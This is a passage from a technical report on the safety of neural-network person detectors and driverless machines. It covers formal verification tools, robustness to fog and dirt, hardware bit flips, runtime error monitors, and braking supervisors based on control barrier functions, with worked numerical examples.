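The calculated bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest a in one neuron with the largest a in the other. The tool can tighten the bound by splitting the range of a at 0.5. For a between 0.4 and 0.5, k is at most 0.8 and the score is at least 0.3. For a between 0.5 and 0.6, h is at least 0.7 and the score is at least 0.4. Both minimum scores exceed 0.25, which proves that the machine always stops.

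Each further split can double the number of cases, and a real network has millions of weights. A tool may therefore run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools in the 2025 contest all seem to be converging on a more refined version of this method. These tools bound the neurons with sloping lines instead of fixed ranges, split the problem where necessary and run the calculations on graphics processors.

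The table shows the four highest-ranked tools in the contest's regular track. The last two columns also include cases where a tool claimed to have found a counterexample but did not supply it.

| Tool | Problems solved | Of these, proofs | Incorrect results, exact check | Incorrect results, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 1,382 | 5 | 17 |
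| PyRAT | 2,092 | 1,074 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 926 | 2 | 20 |

The two checks differ because computers round numbers differently. The organisers found counterexamples that broke the required property on one computer but not on another. When they accepted a deviation of one millionth, more counterexamples counted as valid, and more claimed proofs turned out to be wrong. A proof about a machine's network should therefore account for the rounding of the computer that will run it. The tool that produces the proof also needs checking, and the organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that other programs can check. They scheduled the next contest for July 2026 in Lisbon, according to VNN-COMP's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*.

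The contest also shows how far these tools are from handling a complete person detector. Its object detector is a simplified version of YOLOv2, a well-known network for finding objects in pictures, in which the developers replaced the main part with a much smaller network. The detector processes pictures of 52 × 52 pixels, whereas a 640 × 480 picture has more than 100 times as many. The property to prove is that at least one of the detector's boxes still reports the object with sufficient confidence despite any disturbance within the bounds. This property does suit a danger zone quite well.

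Another set of problems concerns camera movement. In the examples Kaulen and colleagues give, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A camera mounted near a running machine probably vibrates more than that.

Developers can verify robustness to natural disturbances more easily if they describe the disturbances with a few numbers. In one contest problem, a network generates camera pictures of a vehicle from its distance and four other numbers, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verification tool can then examine five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The same approach might work for fog of varying density at a danger zone. But the proof would apply only to pictures that the generator can produce, and somebody would have to show that those pictures resemble real fog.

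### Dirt, fog and a new hall

Testing and training a detector on altered pictures is much more practical than proving that it is robust to natural disturbances. The developers add simulated dirt, glare, fog or blur in several strengths to correctly labelled pictures. They then measure the misses separately for each type and strength, because an overall average could hide that the detector copes with fog but fails in glare.

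The same alterations can increase the variety of the training data. The Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that training on shifted, rotated and otherwise altered pictures reduces how far the network has to extrapolate. But a test with the same simulated fog as in training may only show that the network has adapted to the simulation. The developers should therefore reserve at least one type of disturbance for testing, and take some test pictures through a dirty lens rather than simulating the dirt.

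Whether this training is worthwhile can depend on how common the disturbance is. Suppose an ordinary network misses one person in 10,000 through a clean lens and one in 100 through a dirty one. After training on dirty pictures, it misses three in 10,000 through a clean lens and one in 1,000 through a dirty one. If q is the share of entries that happen while the lens is dirty, the two versions miss equally many people when

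(1 − q) × 0.0001 + q × 0.01 = (1 − q) × 0.0003 + q × 0.001

This gives a q of about 2.2%. The robust network misses fewer people only when the lens is dirty for a larger share of entries than that. If somebody cleans the lens every morning and it is dirty for only 1% of entries, the ordinary network is better, so a cleaning schedule may be a good alternative to robust training.

Changed surroundings are harder to simulate because so many things change together. One of the contest's benchmarks illustrates the possible effect. Its developers trained compact networks to recognise German traffic signs and also tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only sign types that also occur in the German collection.

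| Network | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| For pictures of 64 × 64 pixels | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| For pictures of 48 × 48 pixels | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |

The first network made about five times as many errors on Chinese signs as on German ones. These networks use extremely coarse weights, so the figures do not apply directly to a modern person detector. But a manufacturer who tests a detector in one factory and sells it to another should expect it to miss more people in the second factory until a test there shows otherwise.

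### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The assessors first state what the network has to be robust against, then plan and carry out tests, and interpret the results against that goal. For the danger zone, a statistical test might measure how often the network misses a person in thousands of darkened pictures, while in an empirical test people might walk through the real zone in poor light.

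Part 2 deals with formal methods. Assessors who follow it express robustness as a precise property over a defined range of inputs and choose a method that suits both the property and the network. For example, they might try to prove that the decision stays the same under any change of up to one grey level per input value.

The series helps developers make a robustness claim that others can check. It does not set a limit on how many people a detector may miss, so that limit still has to come from the risk assessment. Pavlitska and colleagues examined five network limitations and found that the series covers only one of them, the lack of robustness.

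### What a flipped bit does

Computers store numbers as bits, and a high-energy particle can flip a bit without damaging the hardware. Engineers call this a soft error. How much a flipped bit matters depends on its position. A weight in the common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the size of the number) and 23 for its exact digits.

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
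|---|---|
| the last of the digit bits | 0.50000006 |
| the sign bit | −0.5 |
| the highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The first error is negligible, but the third can swamp everything else the network calculates.

Bits can flip in the weights or in activations, the intermediate results that the network passes from one layer to the next. A wrong activation usually disappears when the computer processes the next frame, but a wrong weight stays in memory and affects every frame until the weights are reloaded.

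Developers can inject such faults to find out how often they matter. They run the network on a picture, run it again with one bit flipped, and compare the results. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, did this with four image recognition networks on a simulated accelerator, a chip designed for neural network arithmetic. They found that only the high-order bits were vulnerable. Layers that average each value with its neighbours reduced the errors. Buffers that store data for repeated use made the errors worse, because the accelerator may read the same wrong value many times.

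The number format also affects how many harmful errors occur. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on this work, compares two 32-bit formats. The format with 21 bits for range and 10 for precision had 260 times as many harmful errors as the one with 5 bits for range and 26 for precision. Developers should therefore choose a format with no more range than the network needs.

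### Are networks vulnerable to soft errors?

TR 5469 states that the vulnerability of deep networks to soft errors is low, and cites the 2017 experiments as one of two sources. In one sense, the evidence supports this. The 2025 retrospective collects results from several studies on how often an injected fault changes a network's output:

| Network | Number format | Share of faults that changed the output |
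|---|---|---|
| NiN | 32-bit floating point | 1.62% |
| NiN | 16-bit floating point | 0.28% |
| VGG16 | 32-bit fixed point | 1.04% |
| ResNet50 | 8-bit integer | 0.25% |
| DAVE, a driving network | 32-bit fixed point | 0.12% |

The studies injected faults in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But in every study, more than 98% of the faults had no effect on the result.

Li and colleagues nevertheless concluded from their 2017 experiments that, without protection, the accelerator they examined could exceed the failure rate permitted for cars by orders of magnitude. A low share of harmful faults does not by itself show that a network is safe from soft errors, because the failure rate is that share multiplied by the number of faults per hour. For example, if a chip has one bit flip every 5,000 hours and 0.5% of these flips change the output, it produces 10⁻⁶ wrong outputs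 per hour, which is exactly the upper limit for performance level d.

The camera at the danger zone differs from these experiments in three important ways. Li and colleagues used a limit of ten failures per billion hours for a car's entire chip, whereas level d allows almost 1,000 for the whole safety function. They also counted every changed classification, including those that would only cause a false stop at a danger zone. Finally, they tested single pictures, so an error lasting one frame counted as a failure, although the machine in the earlier example could tolerate six missed frames.

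A flipped bit in a stored weight is more serious because it could affect every frame. If the machine reloads its weights once per eight-hour shift, the fault lasts four hours on average, and about four people enter the zone in that time.

TR 5469 is right about the typical fault, but its statement is too general to replace an analysis of the actual chip. TR 5469 itself recommends such an analysis, for example by changing individual weights to imitate hardware faults. This method is convenient, but it misses faults in the accelerator's control logic and buffers, which may corrupt many values at once.

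Random fault injection can also require many runs. If 0.1% of faults are harmful, 3,000 injections will find about three of them. Li and colleagues report that one of the follow-up studies made the search more efficient with a tool called BinFI. If flipping one bit of a number does harm, flipping a higher bit usually does too, so BinFI can look for the boundary between harmless and harmful bits by repeatedly halving the range. This takes about five tests for a 32-bit number instead of 32. BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits.

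### Protecting the weights and the arithmetic

Many memories have error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware identify which bit has flipped. For additional protection, the computer can calculate a checksum over all the weights at start-up and at regular intervals, and stop the machine if the result has changed. A network with ten million 32-bit weights takes up 40 megabytes. At ten gigabytes per second, the computer can read through them in four milliseconds, so it could run this check every second with little extra load.

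A checksum over the weights does not detect errors in the arithmetic. Because a network mostly multiplies and adds, developers can check these calculations with an extra neuron whose weights are the sums of the other neurons' weights. Suppose two neurons have the weights (2, 3) and (1, 4), and the inputs are 5 and 6. The correct results are 28 and 29, which add up to 57. A third neuron with the summed weights (3, 7) must also give 57. If a flipped bit turns 28 into 92, the first two results add up to 121 instead, which reveals the error. With non-integer numbers, the check has to allow for small rounding differences.

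Range limits catch many of the largest errors. Developers record the smallest and largest activations in each layer during fault-free runs and add a margin of, for example, 10%. A detector then flags any value outside this range, such as 32,768 in a layer whose values normally run from 0 to 12. In experiments by Li and colleagues, such a detector found about 92% of the faults that would have changed the output. It misses errors that stay within the range, such as a change from 0.5 to 1, but these are less likely to do harm.

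The program can cut an excessive value back to the limit instead of only reporting it. Li and colleagues report that a later tool of this kind, Ranger, made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resistant to faults without reducing their accuracy. However, the fault-free runs used to record the ranges have to include rare situations. If no welder appeared in those runs, an image of a welder might produce unusually high activations, and cutting these back could make the network miss the welder.

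Chip designers can also strengthen the latches, the small circuits that hold a value between two steps of the calculation. Tripling a latch takes 3.5 times the area. Li and colleagues found that protecting the most vulnerable latches with a mix of methods reduced the failure rate of the latches by a factor of 100, for only about 20% more latch area. Another option is redundancy, such as running the network on two separate computers and comparing the results.

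Fault-aware training simulates the expected hardware faults during training, for example by flipping random bits in the activations, so that the network learns not to depend on any single value. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends this for predictable faults. A network trained to tolerate occasional bit flips may still fail if part of the chip breaks permanently and returns zero for every frame. It therefore makes sense to combine this training with checksums or range limits, which can also show maintenance staff that the hardware needs replacing.

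## Detecting errors while the machine is running

Checksums and range limits reveal hardware faults, but they do not detect when the network misses a welder while the hardware is working correctly. To catch such errors, developers can add a monitor, a separate component that checks during operation whether the network's current output can be trusted. The monitor's detection coverage is the share of dangerous errors that it catches in time. At the danger zone, "in time" means within the six missed frames that the machine can tolerate.

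### Coverage and false stops

Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 entries, and a monitor with 90% coverage stops the machine at every alarm. The rate of dangerous misses is then

0.001 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 entries, still 100 times the upper limit for performance level d. To get below the limit with this detector, the coverage would have to exceed 99.9%.

The monitor also raises false alarms. At 20 frames per second it checks 72,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 72 false stops an hour. Operators would probably disconnect the monitor on the first day. To cause only one false stop per eight-hour shift, it could raise a false alarm in at most one in 576,000 frames.

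The developers could require three alarms in a row before the machine stops. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce false stops to about one every 14,000 hours. But a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next, so the real improvement would be much smaller. Waiting for two more frames would also use a third of the six-frame allowance.

High coverage alone is easy to achieve. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a network is safe if its monitor warns on every input, but that the network then performs badly. A coverage figure therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

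### Checking the input

The simplest input monitors use ordinary sensors to check whether the machine is still within its operating domain. A light meter, for example, can show that the hall is too dark for the camera. Developers can sometimes quantify the benefit. In an example from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, half of all uses outside the domain involve a car that has left Germany, and a position check recognises 99% of these. It therefore catches at least 49.5% of all uses outside the domain.

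Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, including kinds that nobody listed in advance. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple version for a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. They calculated the brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) of every training picture. The monitor rejects a new picture if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures.

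Such a monitor would probably detect fog, which removes edges, but not a welder's mask, which changes the four properties of the whole picture very little. If each of the four limits excludes 1% of ordinary pictures, together they can exclude up to 4%, or 2,880 frames an hour.

Its coverage is also hard to establish. *Integrating Testing* argues that developers can measure the false-alarm rate of an advanced detector of this kind because they have plenty of ordinary pictures, but cannot measure its absolute coverage because nobody has a representative collection of everything unfamiliar.

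### Checking the output

An output monitor compares the network's outputs with what is physically possible. For example, a person cannot be five metres tall or float in the air. A walking person moves only a few centimetres between frames, so a jump of two metres indicates an error. So does a person disappearing from the middle of the zone. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, such limits can also adapt to the sequence of inputs.

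Engineers can write these checks as conventional code and test them in the usual way. But the checks can't detect the error if the network never reports the crouching worker, because the output is then "nobody" in every frame, exactly as for an empty zone.

### Checking the network's internal activity

Other monitors check the values inside the network. In the method from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), developers record which neurons in a chosen group are active for each training picture. In operation, the monitor warns if the current pattern differs too much from all the recorded ones. The paper argues that this is easier to certify than a second learned component, because the comparison gives a definite result instead of a statistical one. However, a warning shows only that the pattern is new, and the network's answer may still be right.

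A box monitor instead records the smallest and largest values, much like the range limits against flipped bits. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that it can easily be improved by leaving out the training pictures that the network gets wrong, which are often outliers that make the box too large. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with practically no change in the share of alarms that were justified.

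A newer idea is to check whether the internal features a network normally relies on are present. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if they are absent, even when the image looks ordinary and the output confidence is high.

### Estimating uncertainty

The network's confidence score is the most obvious measure of uncertainty, but it is poor at finding missed objects. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested it on a network that detects road users with a laser scanner. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random frame with an error as more suspicious than a random frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the confidence score's AUROC was only 0.436. This is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so their highest confidence score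 tends to be higher.

Developers can also estimate uncertainty by measuring how much the answers differ between several trained networks, or between several runs of one network with random parts switched off. Neither method detects a mistake that appears in all the answers.

An uncertainty wrapper leaves the network alone and estimates the probability of an error from outside. For the camera, it might work like this:

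1. The developers list measurable factors that affect the network, such as brightness and dirt on the lens.
2. A decision tree uses these factors to divide the test pictures into groups with different error rates.
3. For each group, a program calculates an upper bound on the error rate. If the network misses nobody in 3,000 independent pictures of people in dim light, the bound is 0.1% at 95% confidence.
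4. In operation, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching group and reports its bound. The machine stops if the bound is too high.

People can read such a tree, which is a considerable advantage in an assessment. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to sequences of frames, using traffic signs as its example. But a factor that nobody listed does not affect the estimate. If clothing is not listed, a welder gets the same reassuring bound as anyone else in the same light.

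Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled examples to adjust a finished model so that its error rate stays below a chosen limit. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply a version of it to object detectors. For the camera, the developers would record n entries and lower the score threshold until

(number of missed entries + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

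where α is the highest acceptable miss rate. The added 1 in the numerator assumes the worst for the next entry. With 9,999 recorded entries and an α of 0.001, the detector may miss at most nine of them. For an α of one in a million, the developers would need at least 999,999 recorded entries without a single miss, which would take 114 years at one entry per hour.

The guarantee holds only if the recorded and future entries are independent and come from the same distribution. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the developers have to count entries rather than frames. The guarantee is also only an average, so all nine missed people could be welders.

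Buyers should check which errors a conformal guarantee covers. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), some methods guarantee only that the boxes around detected objects are accurate, and do not cover missed objects. Others enlarge the boxes until they also contain missed objects, which fails in images with no detections. The method of Andéol and colleagues avoids this problem by calibrating the score threshold.

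### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

At the danger zone, a monitor only matters when the network detects nobody, because otherwise the machine stops anyway. In that case, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs can cause false stops and miss errors even if it works perfectly. Suppose a supplier delivers green barrels that appear in no training picture, and the network correctly detects nobody. The monitor would stop the machine unnecessarily. Now suppose a worker in the usual yellow vest crouches half hidden behind a pallet, as in hundreds of training pictures, but the network misses the worker because the score is only 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. The monitor would let this error pass because the picture is familiar.

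Guérin and colleagues measured how far detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting a network's errors. They combined each of three standard picture collections with nine sets of unfamiliar pictures, which contained new kinds of objects, altered pictures or pictures computed to mislead the network, and tested two networks on each combination. Since they knew which set every picture came from, they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. For new kinds of objects, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse with altered and misleading pictures, where it also rejected many correct answers. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether they were scored on detecting unfamiliar inputs or errors.

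The 7% probably understates the problem for a machine, because unfamiliar pictures made up a large part of these tests. Suppose one entry in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the network misses half of these people, while it misses one in 1,000 of the others. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs then catches only about 5% of all misses:

0.0001 × 0.5 / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.05

Many real monitors are poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so both produced similar internal activity. A widely used monitor that measures distances between such activity reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a person detector might process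 a welder much like an empty floor, and its internal activity would then look normal.

### Predicting missed people

Developers can instead train a monitor on the misses themselves. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. Their monitor also uses DINO, a general image model that learned from pictures without labels. It processes each picture in four steps:

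1. YOLOv8 looks for people, and the monitor reads its internal values at three scales.
2. DINO converts the same picture into a general description of 768 numbers.
3. A small trained network turns each of the two results into a list of 64 numbers, which works like an arrow in a 64-dimensional space.
4. The monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between the arrows and rejects the picture if it is below 0.843.

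Each training picture was labelled unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person in it. Training adjusted the two vectors to point the same way for safe pictures and apart for unsafe ones, while YOLOv8 and DINO stayed frozen. In theory, an unfamiliar picture should also trigger an alarm, because two unrelated vectors in 64 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

Zimmermann and colleagues used 64,115 pictures with people from the COCO collection for training and tuning, and another 2,693 for testing. They set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the safe pictures in the tuning data. They then measured the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the pictures the monitor accepted. The last column of the table averages the results for bad weather and five artistic styles, including cartoons and sketches.

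| Monitor | Ordinary pictures | Bad weather | Average of six unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Best result of the monitors for unfamiliar inputs | 65.5% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Learned monitor using DINO alone | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary pictures, this method reduced the share of people missed in accepted pictures from 35.7% to 15.5%, whereas the monitors for unfamiliar inputs had almost no effect. Most of the gain seems to come from training on labelled misses and combining both models, because replacing the angle with an ordinary learned output still gave 83.7%.

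The monitor performs much worse in unusual conditions. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for new conditions as well, but its results show 34.2%. In the cartoons that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 missed four out of five people, so unfamiliar pictures evidently do not always move the arrows apart.

These figures are not detection coverage, which also depends on how many people the rejected pictures contain. If the accepted pictures contained half of all the people, the coverage on ordinary pictures would be

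1 − 0.5 × 15.5 / 35.7 ≈ 78%

A false-alarm rate of 5% per frame would mean 3,600 alarms an hour at the danger zone. The real number could be higher or lower, because every test picture contained people, while the zone is usually empty. Running DINO alongside the detector also adds a delay, which Zimmermann and colleagues leave for future work.

### Rules against silent failures

A silent failure is a confident but wrong output that triggers no error message. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework that detects such failures with explicit rules. Safety engineers write a requirement in a formal language for signals that change over time, and a program converts it into a small monitor. For a simulated car with the object detector YOLOv4, the rule required the detector to give every pedestrian within 30 metres ahead a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90%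 of frames.

To apply the same rule at the danger zone, the monitor stores a 1 for each frame in which a tracked person scores above 0.8 and a 0 for every other frame, then counts the ones among the last 20. The third zero lowers the share of ones to 85% and triggers an alarm, within the allowance of six bad frames.

Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary driving scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult runs the detector's output broke the requirement, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of the failures it caught, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking had disappeared. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

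With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, and Yang and Wang calculate an upper bound of 3.6% per run for the false-alarm rate. If each run lasted one minute, this bound would allow about two false stops an hour.

In both undetected failures, the network misclassified the pedestrian with high confidence as another object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that a real pedestrian must not receive the label "statue". But a monitor cannot apply this rule during operation, because that requires already knowing which objects are real pedestrians. A usable version might check that objects labelled "statue" do not move.

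The rule also works only if the network detects the person at least once. If the network misses a worker in white overalls from the first frame onward, the worker is never tracked and the monitor has nothing to count. The 93.5% therefore applies to detections that become unstable in a simulator, and is weak evidence about people whom the network never detects.

### How monitors compare

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on the same runway detector, adapting most of the methods from other groups. They used 2,212 pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The detector was wrong in 20.2% of the pictures, counting badly placed boxes as errors. The shares below follow from their results.

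| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain (aircraft position and attitude) | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar input (the four picture properties) | 20% | 19% |
| Internal activity (a box monitor) | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of all pictures at random would catch 20% of the wrong answers and reject 20% of the correct ones. On these pictures, the first two monitors were hardly better than that, although finding errors is not their direct purpose. Only the box monitor was clearly better. The three monitors caught largely different errors, but Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

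The monitors ranked differently when the pictures were degraded. With slight noise, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of all pictures. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of pictures, and the box monitor caught only 6% of these errors. It therefore makes sense to filter out badly degraded pictures before relying on a monitor of internal activity.

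In other recent tests, high coverage also led to many false alarms. The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues trained to recognise frames with missed road users raised false alarms in 64% of error-free frames at 90% coverage, and in 76% at 95%. Giving it four frames instead of one improved the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. The 0.1% false-alarm rate in the running example is therefore very optimistic for a monitor with 90% coverage.

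A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many errors at the chosen threshold. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) compared their monitor with three older ones on two collections of street scenes and two detectors. Their monitor had the highest AUROC in all four combinations, but in one of them it failed to flag 21% of the frames with missed objects, while two simpler monitors failed to flag only 6%.

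A monitor that is too weak to judge a single picture can still detect a lasting change. *TERMon* (2026) reports a monitor that flagged 13.6% of pictures from an unfamiliar collection and 1% of ordinary ones. Over 1,000 frames, that means about 136 alarms instead of 10, enough to reveal that somebody has installed a different camera. Slow drift over months also calls for regular checks by people.

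The benefit of an alarm depends on how the machine responds, such as by stopping or switching to a backup function. *RESCUE* (2026) compared robot runs with and without an intervention after the alarm. Some monitors that scored well in conventional tests did more harm than good when the comparison accounted for false alarms, timing and the drawbacks of intervening.

### Does a learned monitor need its own monitor?

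If a learned detector needs a monitor to be trustworthy, a learned monitor would seem to need one too. The usual reply is that the monitor has a simpler task and makes different errors from the detector.

A monitor that only has to recognise glare or a dirty lens has a simpler task than the person detector. It is doubtful whether this also holds for recognising missed people, since a network that could do so reliably would itself be a better person detector. The task is easier if the monitor only recognises scenes in which misses are common, such as those with many half-hidden objects. But then it also raises an alarm in many such scenes where the detector has missed nobody, which may partly explain the high false-alarm rates.

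Developers can measure a monitor's coverage on the detector's actual misses instead of assuming that the two make different errors. A monitor that recognises 99% of all people may recognise only 60% of those the detector misses, and its coverage is then 60%. To show a coverage of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 misses. At one miss per 1,000 entries, collecting these takes about 29,000 entries. The result holds only if future misses resemble those tested. A monitor trained on the same pictures as the detector may miss the same people.

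Monitoring does not lead to an infinite regress if the monitor only has to reduce the remaining misses by a known factor. A monitor with 90% coverage may be wrong far more often than the complete safety function. If that is not enough, a second monitor that catches 90% of the remaining misses would reduce them to one in 100,000 entries, but would also cause more false stops.

The objection is much stronger if the monitor alone must meet the safety requirement. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes several designs, including one in which the learned component no longer counts as safety-related and the monitor has to meet the integrity level originally assigned to it. The developers also have to analyse common-cause failures and show that the monitor and the component are sufficiently independent. A coverage of 90% is far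 too low for this role, and using a learned monitor would only move the original problem from one network to another. A conventional monitor avoids this problem because engineers can verify it with existing methods, but it needs its own sensor to detect people whom the network never reports.

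## Backup functions and safe limits

A monitor's alarm helps only if something safe then takes over. In one common design, *switching*, the monitor transfers control from the learned component to a simpler backup function, often just a stop. In another, *limiting*, a conventional supervisor keeps the learned component's commands within a safe range, whether or not there is an alarm.

Suppose a learned planner chooses the route and speed of a driverless truck in a warehouse. The truck travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops within 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre.

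### Switching to a backup function

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a backup system saved an F-16 fighter in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. The backup, Auto GCAS, predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The design works the same way when the primary controller is a neural network instead of a person, because the backup does not depend on why the primary controller has gone wrong.

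On the truck, a supervisor could do the following ten times per second:

1. It receives the planner's command.
2. It calculates where the truck would be one step later, which is 20 centimetres further on at full speed.
3. If the truck could still brake to a standstill from there, the command passes unchanged.
4. Otherwise the supervisor applies the brakes fully.

When the truck is 1.3 metres from the next obstacle, the command passes because the next position would leave 1.1 metres, which is still enough to stop. One step later, the next position would leave only 0.9 metres, so the truck brakes at once and stops 10 centimetres short of the obstacle. More generally, ISO/IEC explains that the decision to switch has to come while the machine can still reach a safe state despite its inertia.

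This lets engineers verify the braking function thoroughly without having to repeat the work when the developers retrain the planner. Hobbs and colleagues add that a learned backup can propose escape manoeuvres, provided that a verified checker accepts only those that end in a safe state, and that the machine keeps the last accepted manoeuvre until it has a new one. The checker then has to be as dependable as a conventional backup would be.

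Designers also have to decide when the learned component gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the alarm ends, flickering glare could make the truck brake and accelerate several times in a few seconds, which wears out the brakes. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a release condition is met. For example, Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, while a machine might wait until someone presses a reset button.

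### Keeping commands within safe limits

The simplest limit is a fixed one, such as a maximum speed. For a machine with inertia, the right limit depends on its current state, because 2 m/s is harmless in an empty hall and dangerous half a metre from a shelf. Control engineers express this with a safety measure h(x), where the machine's state x is safe as long as h(x) is not negative.

For the truck, the state consists of its speed v and its distance d from the nearest obstacle. A suitable h is the distance left over after full braking:

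h = d − v²/4

At 2 m/s this is d − 1. Hobbs and colleagues use a measure of the same form for a car approaching a wall.

Checking that h is positive now is not enough, because the truck may be about to use up the remaining distance too quickly. The supervisor therefore also enforces the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and rises with h. The safety measure h can fall quickly far from the limit but only slowly near it, and at h = 0 it cannot fall at all. If α(h) is a constant times h, h can shrink no faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero.

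For the truck, the distance shrinks at the speed v, and an acceleration a changes the braking distance at the rate v × a/2. The condition becomes

−v − v × a/2 ≥ −αh, or a ≤ 2 × (αh/v − 1)

| Distance at 2 m/s | h | Highest permitted acceleration, α = 1 per second | Highest permitted acceleration, α = 4 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | 6 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² | 0 |
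| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

The supervisor then chooses the permitted command closest to the one the planner requests. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form of this rule, which minimises the squared difference between the two commands, subject to the barrier condition. Suppose the machine is two metres from a shelf and the planner requests an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². With α = 1 the supervisor brakes at 1 m/s² instead, and with α = 4 it allows the requested acceleration. If the planner requests braking at 1.5 m/s², the supervisor changes nothing in either case.

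*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) describes an earlier variant, which uses a function that becomes infinite at the edge of the safe region. The machine stays inside the region as long as the function is kept finite.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the truck starts in a safe state, it brakes as well as the formula assumes, and d is correct. If somebody steps out from behind a shelf 0.6 metres ahead, h jumps to −0.4. The condition then requires harder braking than the truck can deliver, and the truck hits the person at about 1.3 m/s. If a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², a truck that starts to brake 1 metre before a shelf hits it at 1.4 m/s. Engineers can use the worst expected floor in the formula, but this also makes the limit stricter when the floor is dry.

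### Which errors each design contains

| Error | Switching | Limiting |
|---|---|---|
| The planner steers too fast towards a shelf that a laser scanner measures correctly | contained if the monitor checks commands | contained |
| The planner stops sending commands | contained if the monitor checks for missing signals | contained only if the supervisor brakes by default |
| Glare blinds the camera, and the monitor notices in time | contained | not contained by the limit |
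| The network misses a person, and nothing else detects that person | not contained | not contained |
| A person appears within the stopping distance | not contained | not contained |

Limits on commands do not help when the network fails to detect a person, if the supervisor gets its distances from that network. If the network reports nobody, d is the distance to the far wall, h is large, and the supervisor correctly approves a command to drive on at full speed. Limiting therefore protects against bad decisions far better than against bad perception. To protect against both, the supervisor needs a distance from a sensor independent of the network, such as a safety-rated laser scanner.

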